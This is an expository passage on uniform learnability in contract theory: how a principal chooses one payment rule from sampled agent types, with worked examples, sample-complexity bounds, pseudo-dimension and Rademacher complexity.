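# Uniform learnability and choosing contracts from samples of agent types

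## What is a contract, and what does a sample of agents tell the principal?

Uniform learnability is a condition from statistical learning theory for problems where a decision-maker must pick one option for a whole population after seeing only some of its members. When the condition holds, the option with the best average on those members is, with high probability, nearly the best on average for the whole population. One recent use is in contract theory, the part of economics that studies how to pay for work when the payer can see the result but not the effort behind it. There, the decision-maker is an employer or a platform that must set one payment rule for many workers using data on a few.

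YouTube sets rules of this kind for its Partner Program, which has over 3 million creators, according to YouTube (2026). YouTube's earnings overview lists the creator's share as 55% of net advertising revenue on ordinary videos, 45% of the revenue allocated to their Shorts, and 70% of what fans pay through memberships and tips. These posted percentages are the same for someone filming in a bedroom and someone with a paid crew.

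A platform can try a new rate on a few people before changing it for everyone. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, offered random samples of Boston Uber drivers a lease that replaced Uber's percentage fee. A VoxEU column on the experiment also describes random cuts to the fee. Høgsgaard (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts*, considers a music platform that tests several revenue shares on a small group of musicians and then sets one for the whole site.

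Workers' effort depends on how they are paid, and some workers are more productive than others. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, measured both effects in a field experiment with online data-entry workers, who chose between a randomised hourly wage and a standard piece rate. Working for the fixed wage cut output by 8.74% of the mean. Raising the hourly offer by 10% attracted a marginal worker whose productivity was higher by 1.90% of the mean. That pattern persisted after controls for demographics and work experience, so an employer could not have inferred the difference from an application form alone. The effects may be quite different in size for other kinds of work, but a model of the problem needs to include both the response of effort to pay and the differences between workers.

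### The hidden-action model

*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Nobel Prize, 2016) traces modern contract theory to the late 1970s, and especially to Bengt Holmström's 1979 article on paying workers whose actions the employer cannot observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the version that computer scientists now use.

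A contract has two parties, a principal (she) and an agent (he). The principal offers the contract, and the agent then takes one of n actions. Action a costs him cₐ ≥ 0 and leads to outcome j, one of m possible outcomes, with probability fₐⱼ. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so she can base payments only on the outcome. A contract is therefore a list of m non-negative payments, t = (t₁, …, tₘ). When outcome j occurs, the principal collects a reward rⱼ ≥ 0, whose size both sides knew in advance, and pays the agent tⱼ.

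The agent's type, θ = (f, c), consists of his outcome probabilities f and his cost c for each action. In *Bayesian Agency*, Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) suggest thinking of types as the skill profiles of salespeople, where a more skilled salesperson gets better sales from the same effort.

Faced with a contract t, the agent works out his expected utility from each action a,

Σⱼ fₐⱼ tⱼ − cₐ,

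and takes the action for which this is highest, his best response. The principal's expected utility from him is then

u(θ, t) = Σⱼ fₐⱼ (rⱼ − tⱼ),

where a is now the action he has chosen.

One action always costs the agent nothing, and payments cannot be negative, so every agent can secure a utility of at least zero and has no reason to walk away. By convention, when several actions are equally good for the agent, he takes the one the principal prefers. Dütting and colleagues justify this rule in their survey on the grounds that a small change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer that action.

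Both parties are also risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoffs. Holmström's 1979 worker was risk-averse, and much of the difficulty came from his wish for insurance. Here the ban on negative payments creates the difficulty instead. Without it, a principal who knew the agent's type could charge him a fixed fee and let him keep the entire reward. He would choose the action that was best for the two of them jointly, the fee would transfer the gains to her, and there would be no incentive problem.

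### One salesperson, five contracts

The slides for *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, by Ponitka, Dütting and colleagues, use the example of a salesperson with two actions. Low effort is free and brings either no sale or a $200 sale, with equal chances. High effort costs the salesperson $100 and brings either a $200 sale or a $500 sale, also with equal chances. The expected reward is $100 under low effort and $350 under high effort. The slides include the contract with payments of $0, $100 and $400, and the 10% commission; the other rows are calculated the same way.

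| Payments for no sale, small sale, big sale | Agent's choice | Principal's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $0, $0 | low effort | $100 |
| $0, $20, $50 (10% commission) | low effort | $90 |
| $0, $100, $400 | high effort | $100 |
| $0, $80, $200 (40% commission) | high effort | $210 |
| $0, $0, $200 (bonus for a big sale) | high effort | $250 |

A 10% commission is worse than paying nothing because the principal pays it without changing what the agent does. Payments of $100 and $400 induce high effort but use up the whole gain. The lowest commission that induces high effort is 40%, where the agent is indifferent and the tie is broken in the principal's favor. The bonus does better still because it pays only for the outcome that low effort can never produce. No contract could earn the principal more than $250 here, since high effort creates $350 of reward at a cost of $100.

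Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, study the following classes of contract:

- A linear contract pays a fixed share α of the reward, tⱼ = α rⱼ, with α between 0 and 1. Commissions, royalties and YouTube's percentages have this form.
- A bounded contract has a separate payment for each outcome, each between 0 and 1. The 1 is a choice of units; in the salesperson's case it could stand for $500.
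- An unlimited contract also has a separate payment for each outcome, with no upper limit on any of them.

If no reward exceeds 1, every linear contract is also bounded, and every bounded contract also belongs to the unlimited class. A larger class can raise the principal's best achievable utility but never lower it, and the $40 difference between the commission and the bonus is an example of such a gain. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the best linear contract does as well as any other contract, so the principal only needs to search over the single number α.

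### From one agent to a population

The table took one line of arithmetic per contract because the salesperson's type was known. A platform faces a population. In the model, each agent's type is an independent draw from a distribution D, and the principal must offer the same contract to all of them. (She could instead post a menu and let each agent choose from it, as Herbst's workers did between two pay schemes. The problem here is the single contract.)

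Economists and computer scientists first studied the case in which the principal knows D. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that even in this case, finding the best contract is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. It is also NP-hard to find a contract that is guaranteed to come within a factor of the optimum that grows more slowly than the number of types. Linear contracts avoid this difficulty because they have only one number to tune.

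Dütting and colleagues take away the knowledge of D and give the principal a sample S of N types, θ₁, …, θ_N, drawn independently from it. Each contract t now has two values. One is its expected utility in the population,

u(D, t) = the expectation of u(θ, t) when θ comes from D,

which the principal wants to make large and cannot observe. The other is its average over the sample,

u(S, t) = (1/N) × [u(θ₁, t) + … + u(θ_N, t)],

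which she can compute. Her task is to use the sample to choose a contract from a given class so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected utility is within ε of the best in that class. The accuracy ε is how much utility she is willing to lose. The confidence 1 − δ allows for an unlucky sample. Since she knows nothing about D, the promise has to hold for every D, and the question is how large N must be. The obvious method is to take the contract with the highest sample average, the empirical maximiser.

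Success is measured against the best contract in the class, which may be worse than the best contract overall. A principal who restricts herself to commissions and learns perfectly will still earn $210 from the salesperson and never find the $250 bonus. The sample size also doesn't measure computing time. A list of N types is a known mix of types, so finding its best bounded contract can be as hard as the problem that Castiglioni and colleagues studied. Dütting and colleagues therefore assume a routine that finds a good contract for the list, and count only samples.

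### What one sample contains

Each sample in this setting is an agent's full type, which specifies every action open to him, what each action would cost him, and how likely each outcome would be under it. The principal can use this to compute the agent's best response to any contract, including contracts nobody has offered him. From one sampled agent, she can therefore compute the value u(θ, t) for every contract t in the class.

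A sampled agent type gives the principal far more information than a sales record. As Ponitka and colleagues note, a full type reveals the expected utility of every contract, while an outcome reveals only the realised utility of one. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan, 2014) also models worker types as independent draws from an unknown distribution, but the requester sees only the outcome under the contract she posted that round. Learning from outcomes alone can be much harder.

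It is unclear whether anyone has data of the richer kind. The slides give the example of an insurer with a sample of health records, where the type is a person's predisposition to illness and the contract is the policy. A closely monitored pilot might also provide something close to it. The Boston experiment would not, at least not directly, because it showed how drivers behaved on the terms they got, and their costs had to be inferred. Høgsgaard requires slightly less than full types. The principal must be able to compute the sample average of any contract she considers, but this still includes contracts no agent has faced. The assumption is strong, but it means that the principal can be misled only by which agents happened to be in her sample.

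### Two types and one unknown share

Dütting and colleagues use a small example in one of their proofs that shows how that can happen. The principal receives a reward of 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if he fails. A type A agent succeeds with probability 1/2 at no cost, and costlier effort would not improve his chances. A type B agent succeeds with probability 1/2 if he takes an action that costs him 1/4, and otherwise he is certain to fail.

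Under a linear contract with share α, type B gets α/2 − 1/4 from working and 0 from not working, so he works only if α is at least 1/2. A share of 1/2 is a critical value, a value at which an agent switches action and the principal's expected reward jumps.

Let q be the share of type A in the population. If α is below 1/2, only the As produce anything, and the principal earns (1 − α) × q/2, which is at most q/2, reached at α = 0. If α is 1/2 or more, everybody produces, and she earns (1 − α)/2, which is at most 1/4, reached at α = 1/2. Her best choice is therefore either to pay nothing and rely on the As, or to pay half and get the Bs to work as well. Paying nothing is better whenever q exceeds 1/2.

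If q = 0.6, the right choice is α = 0, which is worth 0.30, while α = 1/2 is worth 0.25. The principal does not know q, so she picks the contract with the higher average in her sample. The average for α = 1/2 is exactly 1/4 whatever the mix of types, and the average for α = 0 is half the sampled share of As. If she breaks ties in favor of α = 0, she therefore errs when As make up less than half the sample. This happens about 17% of the time with ten samples and under 2% of the time with a hundred.

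The error costs her 0.05. With ε = 0.05, either choice would have met the target and she would have needed no data. With ε = 0.04, the wrong choice fails, and the chance of failure is the 17% or 2% given above, depending on N. If q is 0.52 instead, a hundred samples mislead her about three times in ten, but the wrong choice costs only 0.01. She is most often wrong when the loss is small, which is why the goal is to find a contract within ε of the best rather than to identify the best one.

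The principal can also choose the right contract but misjudge its value. With q = 0.6, a sample of ten agents includes eight or more of type A about 17% of the time. She then correctly picks α = 0, but expects to earn at least 0.40 when her true expected payoff is 0.30.

The example is easier for the principal than the general problem because sampling error affects only one of the two contracts in contention. When contracts set a separate payment for each of many outcomes, she must compare a continuum of them, and nearly every one has some error in its sample average. The contract with the highest average may be one whose average the sample happened to overstate by a lot. The formal guarantee therefore requires the averages of all contracts in the class to be accurate simultaneously.

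## Why is the empirically best parameter near-optimal?

Dütting and colleagues justify choosing the contract with the highest sample average with an argument that applies to any parameterised class of functions. Such a class has inputs i, parameters p, and a value F(i, p) for choosing p when the input is i. In the contract problem, the input is an agent's type, the parameter is a contract, and F(i, p) is the principal's expected utility when an agent of that type faces that contract.

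As with contracts, each parameter p has an expected value F(D, p) under an unknown distribution D and an empirical average F(S, p) over a sample S. The decision-maker wants to choose p\*, the parameter whose expected value is the highest possible, OPT. But she can only find p̂, the parameter with the highest empirical average.

### The definition

A class is (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable if, for every distribution D, a sample S of N independent draws satisfies

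|F(S, p) − F(D, p)| ≤ ε for all parameters p at once

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability 1 − δ applies to all parameters at once. The decision-maker draws one sample, and if even one parameter's average is off by more than ε, that sample counts as a failure. Under a weaker guarantee, each parameter's average, considered separately, would be accurate with probability 1 − δ. Different samples can then be bad for different parameters, and every possible sample may be bad for some parameter.

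The probability bound must hold for every distribution D with the same N, so N has to be chosen without knowing D. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) defines the same kind of accuracy for one given distribution, which lets N depend on D. That version is less useful to a principal who does not know D, because she could not tell which N applied to her.

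Kleywegt and Shapiro, in *The Sample Average Approximation Method for Stochastic Discrete Optimization*, construct a problem with just three options in which the required N depends heavily on D. Here it is with the signs reversed, so that higher is better, and with one of their free numbers set to 1,000. A rare event has probability 1 in 1,001. The first option earns 1 in normal times and loses 2,000 in the rare event. The second loses 2 in normal times and earns 1,000 in the rare event. The third always earns 0, and it is the best of the three, because the other two each lose about 1 on average. Yet no sample of 500 or fewer ever points to it. If the rare event is absent from the sample, the first option looks best, and if it occurs even once, the second does. A large enough sample gets the answer right, but by making the event rarer and the stakes higher one can push the required size up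 without limit. No single N works for all distributions of this kind. (The stakes have to keep growing for this to happen, so the example depends on values that have no bounds.)

Sample averages are much more reliable for the population of A and B agents from the earlier example. Let q be the share of As in the population and q̂ their share in the sample. For a linear contract with α below 1/2, the empirical average differs from the expected value by (1 − α)|q̂ − q|/2. For α of 1/2 or more, the two are equal. The largest gap over all linear contracts is therefore |q̂ − q|/2, at α = 0. With 100 agents, this gap exceeds 0.05 less than 5% of the time, whatever q is. So if A and B are the only possible types, the class of linear contracts is (0.05, 0.05, 100)-uniformly learnable. The class is infinite, but all its contracts' errors come from the difference between q̂ and q, so bounding the error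 at α = 0 bounds the others.

### The proof in three inequalities

Suppose that S is a good sample, meaning that every average is within ε of its expected value. Then:

1. F(D, p̂) ≥ F(S, p̂) − ε, because the average at p̂ is accurate.
2. F(S, p̂) ≥ F(S, p\*), because p̂ has the highest average in the sample.
3. F(S, p\*) ≥ F(D, p\*) − ε, because the average at p\* is accurate too.

Combining the three inequalities gives F(D, p̂) ≥ OPT − 2ε. This holds whenever the sample is good, so the empirical maximiser loses at most 2ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the averages are accurate to within ε/2, the loss is at most ε, which is how Balcan and colleagues state the result.

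The factor of 2 is there because the sample can underestimate the best parameter and overestimate another, each by up to ε. For example, if ε = 0.05, the best parameter, worth 0.50, and another worth 0.40 could both average 0.45 in the sample. If the tie is broken in favor of the second parameter, the loss is 0.10.

The first inequality needs a stronger guarantee than the third, although they look alike. The parameter p\* depends on D and not on the sample, so the third inequality only needs accuracy at one fixed parameter, which the ordinary law of large numbers provides. The parameter p̂ changes with the sample, and the decision-maker picked it because its average was high. In *Statistical Learning Theory*, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) warn that the method can go completely wrong here, because the standard bounds on the error of an average hold for a function fixed before seeing the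 data, whereas the function determined by p̂ is chosen using the data. Since nobody knows in advance which parameter will be chosen, the simplest safeguard is to require accuracy at all of them.

The proof also needs less than the definition provides. It requires only that the average at p̂ is not too high and the average at p\* is not too low. A mediocre contract whose average is far too low does no harm, because the principal would not have chosen it anyway. The two-sided condition further ensures that, on a good sample, the principal's forecast, F(S, p̂), is within ε of what she will actually earn on average. In the A and B example, she could pick the right contract and still expect far too much from it, and uniform learnability limits that mistake as well.

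### Other names for the same ideas

Most of the literature calls this condition uniform convergence. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) defines it for classification, where each parameter is a rule for labelling inputs, such as deciding whether a picture shows a cat. A class of rules has uniform convergence if for every ε and δ there is a finite sample size such that, under any distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε of its true error rate. In the terms used here, for every ε and δ the class is (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable for some N.

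Sterkenburg contrasts this with agnostic PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability, which requires a method that, given enough data, picks a rule whose true error rate is within ε of the lowest in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ. "Agnostic" means that the class need not contain a perfect rule. Despite its name, uniform learnability is a property of the estimates, like uniform convergence, whereas PAC learnability is a property of the choice. The lemma shows that accurate estimates lead to a good choice. Its converse is false, since *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) describes problems that the empirically best choice solves without uniform convergence.

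The method of taking the best sample average also has more than one name. In statistical learning theory, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf date to Russia in the 1960s, it is called empirical risk minimisation, because that field usually measures losses where this problem measures gains. In operations research it is usually called sample average approximation. Shapiro (2001), in *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, finds it difficult to say who started the method. Versions appeared independently in simulation and in statistics in the early 1990s, and some authors called it sample-path optimization.

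Operations researchers often sample for a different reason. They may know D exactly but be unable to compute with it. Shapiro gives the example of 100 independent random quantities with three possible values each, which makes 3¹⁰⁰ scenarios, more than any computer could go through. These researchers can draw as many scenarios as they have computing time for, whereas a platform that wants a larger sample has to find more musicians.

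### Accurate averages with a wrong winner

A thousand coins show why it is not enough for each average to be accurate on its own. Let each input be one toss of 1,000 independent fair coins, and let F(i, p) be 1 if coin p lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Every parameter is worth exactly 1/2. With ten samples, any particular coin lands heads all ten times with probability 1/1,024. The chance that at least one of the thousand does so is

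1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62%.

So the average of any coin chosen in advance is very unlikely to be 1, while the highest average probably is.

This does no harm as long as all the coins are worth the same, but it does if we add a parameter that is worth 0.9 on every input. The new parameter is by far the best, and its sample average is always exactly right. But 62% of the time some coin has a perfect record, so the decision-maker picks that coin and gets only 0.5 on average. In the proof, the third inequality then holds with no error, because p\* is the new parameter, but the first fails by 0.5.

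More data solves the problem here. With 100 samples, the probability that any of the thousand coins averages more than 0.9 is below one in a trillion. The coins are also a harsh test because they are independent, so each one adds a separate chance of a misleading average. Similar contracts tend to share their errors, as the linear contracts did in the A and B example. How large N has to be therefore depends on something subtler than the number of parameters.

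### A class that memorises

In some classes, more data never helps. Let the inputs be numbers between 0 and 1, with one parameter for every finite set of such numbers. The parameter for a set A is worth 1 on inputs in A and 0 on all others. As before, add one parameter worth 0.9 on every input.

Suppose that D is a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution, so that each individual number has probability zero. Any finite set then also has probability zero, and its parameter has an expected value of 0. If the decision-maker chooses a finite set before sampling, her sample will miss it with probability 1, so the parameter's sample average will equal its expected value. Considered separately, each parameter in this class can therefore be estimated exactly from a sample of one.

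But once she has the sample S, she can consider the parameter for S itself, which has a higher sample average, 1 rather than 0.9. The empirical maximiser is therefore always a finite set that contains the whole sample, and it earns 0 on new inputs. She loses 0.9 with certainty for every N, because a larger sample only gives her more inputs to memorise. The gap between average and expected value at the parameter for S is 1 in every sample, so the class is not (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable for any N when ε and δ are below 1.

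von Luxburg and Schölkopf have a version of this for classification. The correct label is −1 for numbers below 0.5 and +1 for the rest. Their classifier repeats the labels it has seen and answers +1 for every other number. It makes no mistakes on the sample and is wrong on half of all new inputs, which is no better than guessing. Their conclusion is that the fault lies in the class, and that learning requires some restriction on what the class can contain.

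A contract with many separate payments gives the principal more room to fit the quirks of the agents she happened to sample than a single commission does. She still cannot memorise those agents directly, because she cannot name them in the contract.

### The winning average is too high on average

Even when the empirical maximiser is a good choice, its sample average is a biased forecast. The proof takes one line, where E is the expectation over samples:

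E[F(S, p̂)] ≥ E[F(S, p\*)] = F(D, p\*) = OPT.

The inequality holds because, in every sample, the average for p̂ is at least as high as the average for p\*. The first equality holds because p\* does not depend on the sample, so its sample average equals its true value in expectation. Kleywegt and Shapiro give the same argument for costs, where the lowest sample average is too low. On average, the forecast therefore overstates the best achievable value, and overstates the value of the chosen parameter by at least as much.

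In the A and B example with q = 0.6, the best contract is worth 0.30. A principal who samples ten agents and picks the contract that does better on the sample forecasts 0.312 and earns 0.292 on average. Her forecast is too high because she switches to α = 1/2 when the sample makes α = 0 look bad, but accepts the sample's estimate when it makes α = 0 look good. Her earnings fall short because some of those switches are mistakes. With a hundred agents, both averages are within 0.001 of 0.30.

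Kleywegt and Shapiro note that the bias shrinks steadily as the sample grows and tends to be larger when many options are nearly as good as the best. The decline can be slow, and in the numerical experiments of *Bias Reduction in Sample-Based Optimization* (2021), the bias could still be significant at large sample sizes. Uniform learnability does not remove the bias, but it ensures that on a good sample the forecast is at most ε too high. If the principal needs an unbiased forecast, she can set some agents aside, choose the contract without them, and then compute its average on them. That average is unbiased because those agents played no part in the choice. This corrects her forecast but does not improve her choice of contract.

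This bias, known as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, is a current problem in applied work. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, collected 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and found that all but two had used an evaluation method prone to it. They then simulated placing refugees in cities under conditions where no policy could beat random assignment, and the method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real placement algorithms, which used the same kind of method, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not show that the real gains were zero, and one of the teams concerned has since produced estimates with a method that avoids this flaw.

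Bastani and colleagues find that splitting the sample does not fix the problem in their setting, because a statistical model has to estimate how each refugee would have fared in another city, and the model's errors can persist in fresh data. A principal who sees agents' full types does not need to estimate missing outcomes, so she can get a fair forecast by setting some agents aside.

### Adding up the other errors

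So far, the decision-maker has found the exact maximiser over the whole class. In practice, that maximiser may be too hard to compute, and she may prefer to search a smaller class, such as a finite grid of contracts. The lemma extends to both cases if we add the resulting losses to its error bound.

Suppose that she searches a smaller class, and that her optimisation routine returns a parameter whose sample average is within ρ of the highest in that class. Let η be the representation error, the most that the best parameter in the smaller class can fall short of the best in the full class under any distribution. On a good sample, the parameter she ends up with has an expected value of at least

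OPT − 2ε − ρ − η,

where OPT is still the best value in the full class. The proof is the old one with two changes. The second inequality loses ρ, because the chosen parameter may not have quite the highest average. A fourth step then loses η, in going from the best parameter of the smaller class to the best of the full one.

Dütting and colleagues split the allowed error ε into thirds. They require averages accurate to ε/3, which contributes up to 2ε/3 to the total error, and a smaller class with a representation error of at most ε/3. The chosen contract is then within ε + ρ of the best one, where ρ is the optimisation routine's error. For example, with ε = 0.06 and ρ = 0.01, the averages must be accurate to 0.02, the smaller class may add an error of up to 0.02, and the principal ends up within 0.07 of the best contract. The algorithm calls the optimisation routine only once, so a faster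 or more precise routine can replace it without changing the statistical argument.

Of these errors, only the sampling error falls as N grows. The optimisation error ρ falls with better computation, and η falls if the principal searches a larger class. But the averages have to be accurate across the class she searches, so a larger class generally needs more samples for the same accuracy. von Luxburg and Schölkopf describe this as a trade-off between estimation error, which comes from choosing within a class on limited data, and approximation error, which comes from the limits of the class itself. For the salesperson, the approximation error of commissions was $40.

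The smaller class needs some care for contracts. Shapiro does a similar calculation for sample average approximation, replacing a continuous range of options with a finite set of closely spaced ones. That calculation assumes that the expected value changes gradually, so a nearby option is nearly as good. This can fail with contracts, because the principal's reward jumps at critical values. If every agent is type B, a share of 1/2 earns her 0.25, but a share of 0.499 earns her nothing because none of them works. If she could set shares only in multiples of 0.3, she would have to offer 0.6 to get them to work, and would earn 0.20.

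## How many samples make all the averages accurate at once?

A class with finitely many parameters needs only a short calculation. Suppose that there are k parameters and that every value F(i, p) lies between 0 and 1. For a parameter fixed before sampling, Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, bounds the chance that its average over N samples misses its expected value by ε or more. That chance is at most

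2 exp(−2Nε²).

A sample fails if even one of the k averages is that far off. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the union bound. The chance of failure is therefore at most 2k exp(−2Nε²). This is at most δ whenever

N ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²),

so with that many samples the class is (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these sample sizes:

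| Number of parameters | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 2,952 | 18,445 |
| 21 | 1,347 | 5,387 | 33,668 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 14,004 | 87,522 |

The middle row could describe a platform choosing among commissions from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. Going from one parameter to a million multiplies the sample size by less than five. At ε = 0.05, every tenfold increase in the number of parameters adds about 461 samples. Making failure ten times rarer adds the same number, because k and 1/δ enter the formula in the same way.

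Halving ε quadruples N, because the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. This is true even when estimating the bias of a single coin, so a better analysis of the class can't avoid it. The empirical maximiser can be up to 2ε worse than the best contract, so a platform that wants to be within 0.05 of the best of its 21 commissions has to set ε = 0.025 and sample 5,387 agents.

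These numbers are sufficient but often larger than necessary. In the example with types A and B, 100 agents were enough for all linear contracts at once, while the formula requires 738 for a single contract at the same ε and δ. Part of the difference arises because the principal never earns more than 1/2 in that example, and Hoeffding's inequality for that narrower range gives 185. The inequality is also somewhat loose because it must hold for every distribution on the range.

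The union bound adds further slack because it counts the same bad sample once for every commission it affects. In the A and B example, this repeated counting is unnecessary because bounding the error at α = 0 is enough for every commission. With a thousand independent coins, there is much less double counting, so the union bound adds little slack.

If the class is infinite, k is infinite and the formula gives no finite bound. A useful bound for infinite classes has to count parameters that behave alike on a sample as one.

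### Shattering and pseudo-dimension

The standard way to do this is to reduce each value to a yes or a no. Given s inputs i₁, …, i_s with thresholds τ₁, …, τ_s, each parameter p produces a pattern of s answers, which record whether F(i_j, p) ≥ τ_j for each j. A class shatters the s inputs if, for some choice of thresholds, its parameters produce all 2ˢ patterns. The pseudo-dimension of the class, Pdim, is the size of the largest set it shatters. If it shatters sets of every size, its pseudo-dimension is infinite.

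A seller with one good to offer makes a small example. The input is a buyer, the parameter is a posted price, and the value is the seller's revenue, which is the price if the buyer is willing to pay it and zero otherwise. Suppose that the good is worth $5 to Ann and $8 to Bob, and set a threshold of $2 for Ann and $4 for Bob. Four prices then produce all four patterns:

| Price | Revenue from Ann | Revenue from Bob | Thresholds reached |
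|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $3 | $3 | Ann's only |
| $4 | $4 | $4 | both |
| $7 | $0 | $7 | Bob's only |
| $9 | $0 | $0 | neither |

So posted prices shatter this pair, and their pseudo-dimension is at least 2. They cannot shatter any three buyers. The prices that earn at least a given buyer's threshold run from that threshold up to what the good is worth to the buyer, so they form an interval. As the price rises from zero, the pattern changes only where one of the three intervals begins or ends, which happens at most six times. This gives at most seven patterns, but shattering three buyers requires eight. The pseudo-dimension of posted prices is therefore exactly 2, although there are infinitely many prices.

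The definition requires only that some pair can be shattered, although two buyers with identical valuations cannot be shattered because any price that reaches the higher threshold also reaches the lower one.

The memorising class from the previous section has infinite pseudo-dimension because, with all thresholds at 1/2, its parameters produce every pattern on any finite set of inputs. Less artificial classes can have the same problem. *Nearly Tight Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2025) considers an intermediary who trades with a seller and a buyer, and proves that the class of possible profit functions has infinite pseudo-dimension. The paper also constructs a distribution such that, for any sample, some trading mechanism earns nothing on the sample but at least 1/4 on average in the population.

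For a finite class, the pseudo-dimension is at most log₂ of the number of parameters. This is because shattering s inputs takes 2ˢ patterns and each parameter produces only one, so a class that shatters s inputs has at least 2ˢ parameters. The 21 commissions can therefore shatter at most four agents, and a million parameters at most 19 inputs. The pseudo-dimension may be much lower than this bound. A million prices still have a pseudo-dimension of at most 2, because they are part of the class of all prices, and part of a class cannot shatter more inputs than the whole.

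### The general bound

The pseudo-dimension can now replace the number of parameters in the sample bound. If no value F(i, p) exceeds H in absolute size, the class is (ε, δ, N)-uniformly learnable for some

N = O( (H/ε)² × (Pdim + ln(1/δ)) ).

The O hides a constant factor that is the same for every class. Dütting and colleagues take this theorem from *Improved Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Learning* (Li, Long and Srinivasan, 2001). It has the same form as the finite bound, with the pseudo-dimension in place of ln k. Halving the allowed error still quadruples the required sample, and doubling the pseudo-dimension at most doubles it.

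The factor H is essential, because a finite pseudo-dimension is not enough for learnability when the values have no common bound. Kleywegt and Shapiro's example of a rare event has only three options, so its pseudo-dimension is at most 1. Yet no sample size works for all versions of the example, since the stakes, and with them H, can grow without limit.

### From two samples to random signs

The proof took about thirty years to reach this form. The expected value F(D, p) depends on the whole population, which nobody can enumerate. Vapnik and Chervonenkis, whose main paper on the subject appeared in 1971, got around this obstacle by imagining a second sample S′ of the same size as the first. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call S′ a ghost sample because nobody needs to draw it.

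Suppose that some parameter's average on S is off by more than ε. S′ had no part in singling out that parameter, so its average on S′ is an ordinary average. Once N is at least 2/ε², this second average is within ε/2 of the expected value with probability at least 1/2. The two averages then differ by more than ε/2. It follows that

P(some average is off by more than ε) ≤ 2 × P(some parameter's two averages differ by more than ε/2).

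The right-hand side involves only 2N inputs and no longer mentions the population. This step is called symmetrisation.

In classification, where every value is 0 or 1, this nearly finishes the proof. Parameters that agree on all 2N inputs count as one, so the class is effectively finite and the union bound applies. A lemma that several people proved around 1971, usually named after Sauer, limits the number of distinct patterns. If the largest set that the class shatters has d members, then on n inputs it produces at most

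C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n. With d = 2 and n = 100, that is 5,051 patterns out of a conceivable 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. For classes with values 0 and 1, d is known as the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, and it equals the pseudo-dimension.

von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the resulting inequality with explicit constants. For d = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, it requires about 43,000 samples, where a single rule fixed in advance needs 738. Bounds of this kind are better guides to how N grows than to how many people a platform should actually recruit.

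Revenue and utility can take any value in a range, so nearly every parameter may give a different list of values on the sample, and there is no finite number of patterns to count. In *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017) credit Pollard's 1984 book with the definition of pseudo-dimension and a sample bound for this case.

One tool for real values is to introduce random signs. The members of S and S′ all come from the same distribution, so exchanging the first member of S with the first member of S′ changes no probabilities, and the same holds for every other pair. We can therefore toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to exchange them. The difference between a parameter's two averages becomes

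(1/N) × Σⱼ σⱼ [F(iⱼ, p) − F(i′ⱼ, p)],

where each σⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. With the inputs held fixed, the coin tosses are the only randomness left. A large difference now means that some parameter happens to line up with pure noise.

The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well it can do this on average:

R = E[ maxₚ (1/N) × Σⱼ σⱼ F(iⱼ, p) ].

A class with one parameter has R = 0, because its values are as likely to match the signs as to oppose them. The class that memorises always has a parameter for exactly the set of inputs whose sign is +1. If no input repeats, R is therefore 1/2 for every N, which also shows why more data never helps with that class. In classification, von Luxburg and Schölkopf report that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's true error rate exceeds its sample error rate by at most 2R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

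Unlike the pseudo-dimension, R depends on the distribution D, so it can give much smaller sample sizes when D is well behaved. In an example from Balcan and her co-authors, a seller posts one price for each of m items. Each buyer's value for a bundle is the sum of their values for its items, and those values are independent of each other. Earlier bounds required a sample that grew like m log m, but theirs does not depend on m. Relying on the smaller sample requires knowing that the values are independent, which a principal who knows nothing about D cannot assume.

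### Covering numbers and chaining

We can bound R for a class of real-valued functions by grouping parameters that give nearly the same list of values on the sample, with one value per input. If two lists are close, their correlations with the random signs are also close, so checking one is almost as good as checking both. The covering number at scale γ is the smallest number of lists such that every parameter's list lies within distance γ of one of them.

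Haussler showed how the pseudo-dimension bounds these covering numbers for every distribution. They grow at most like a power of 1/γ, with an exponent proportional to the pseudo-dimension, and stay bounded as the sample grows. An infinite class can therefore be replaced by a finite one with a small loss of accuracy, and the union bound applies again.

However, a single set of lists has to be fine enough for the final accuracy, so γ must be about as small as ε. The logarithm of the covering number is then roughly Pdim × ln(1/ε), so the sample bound has an extra factor of ln(1/ε).

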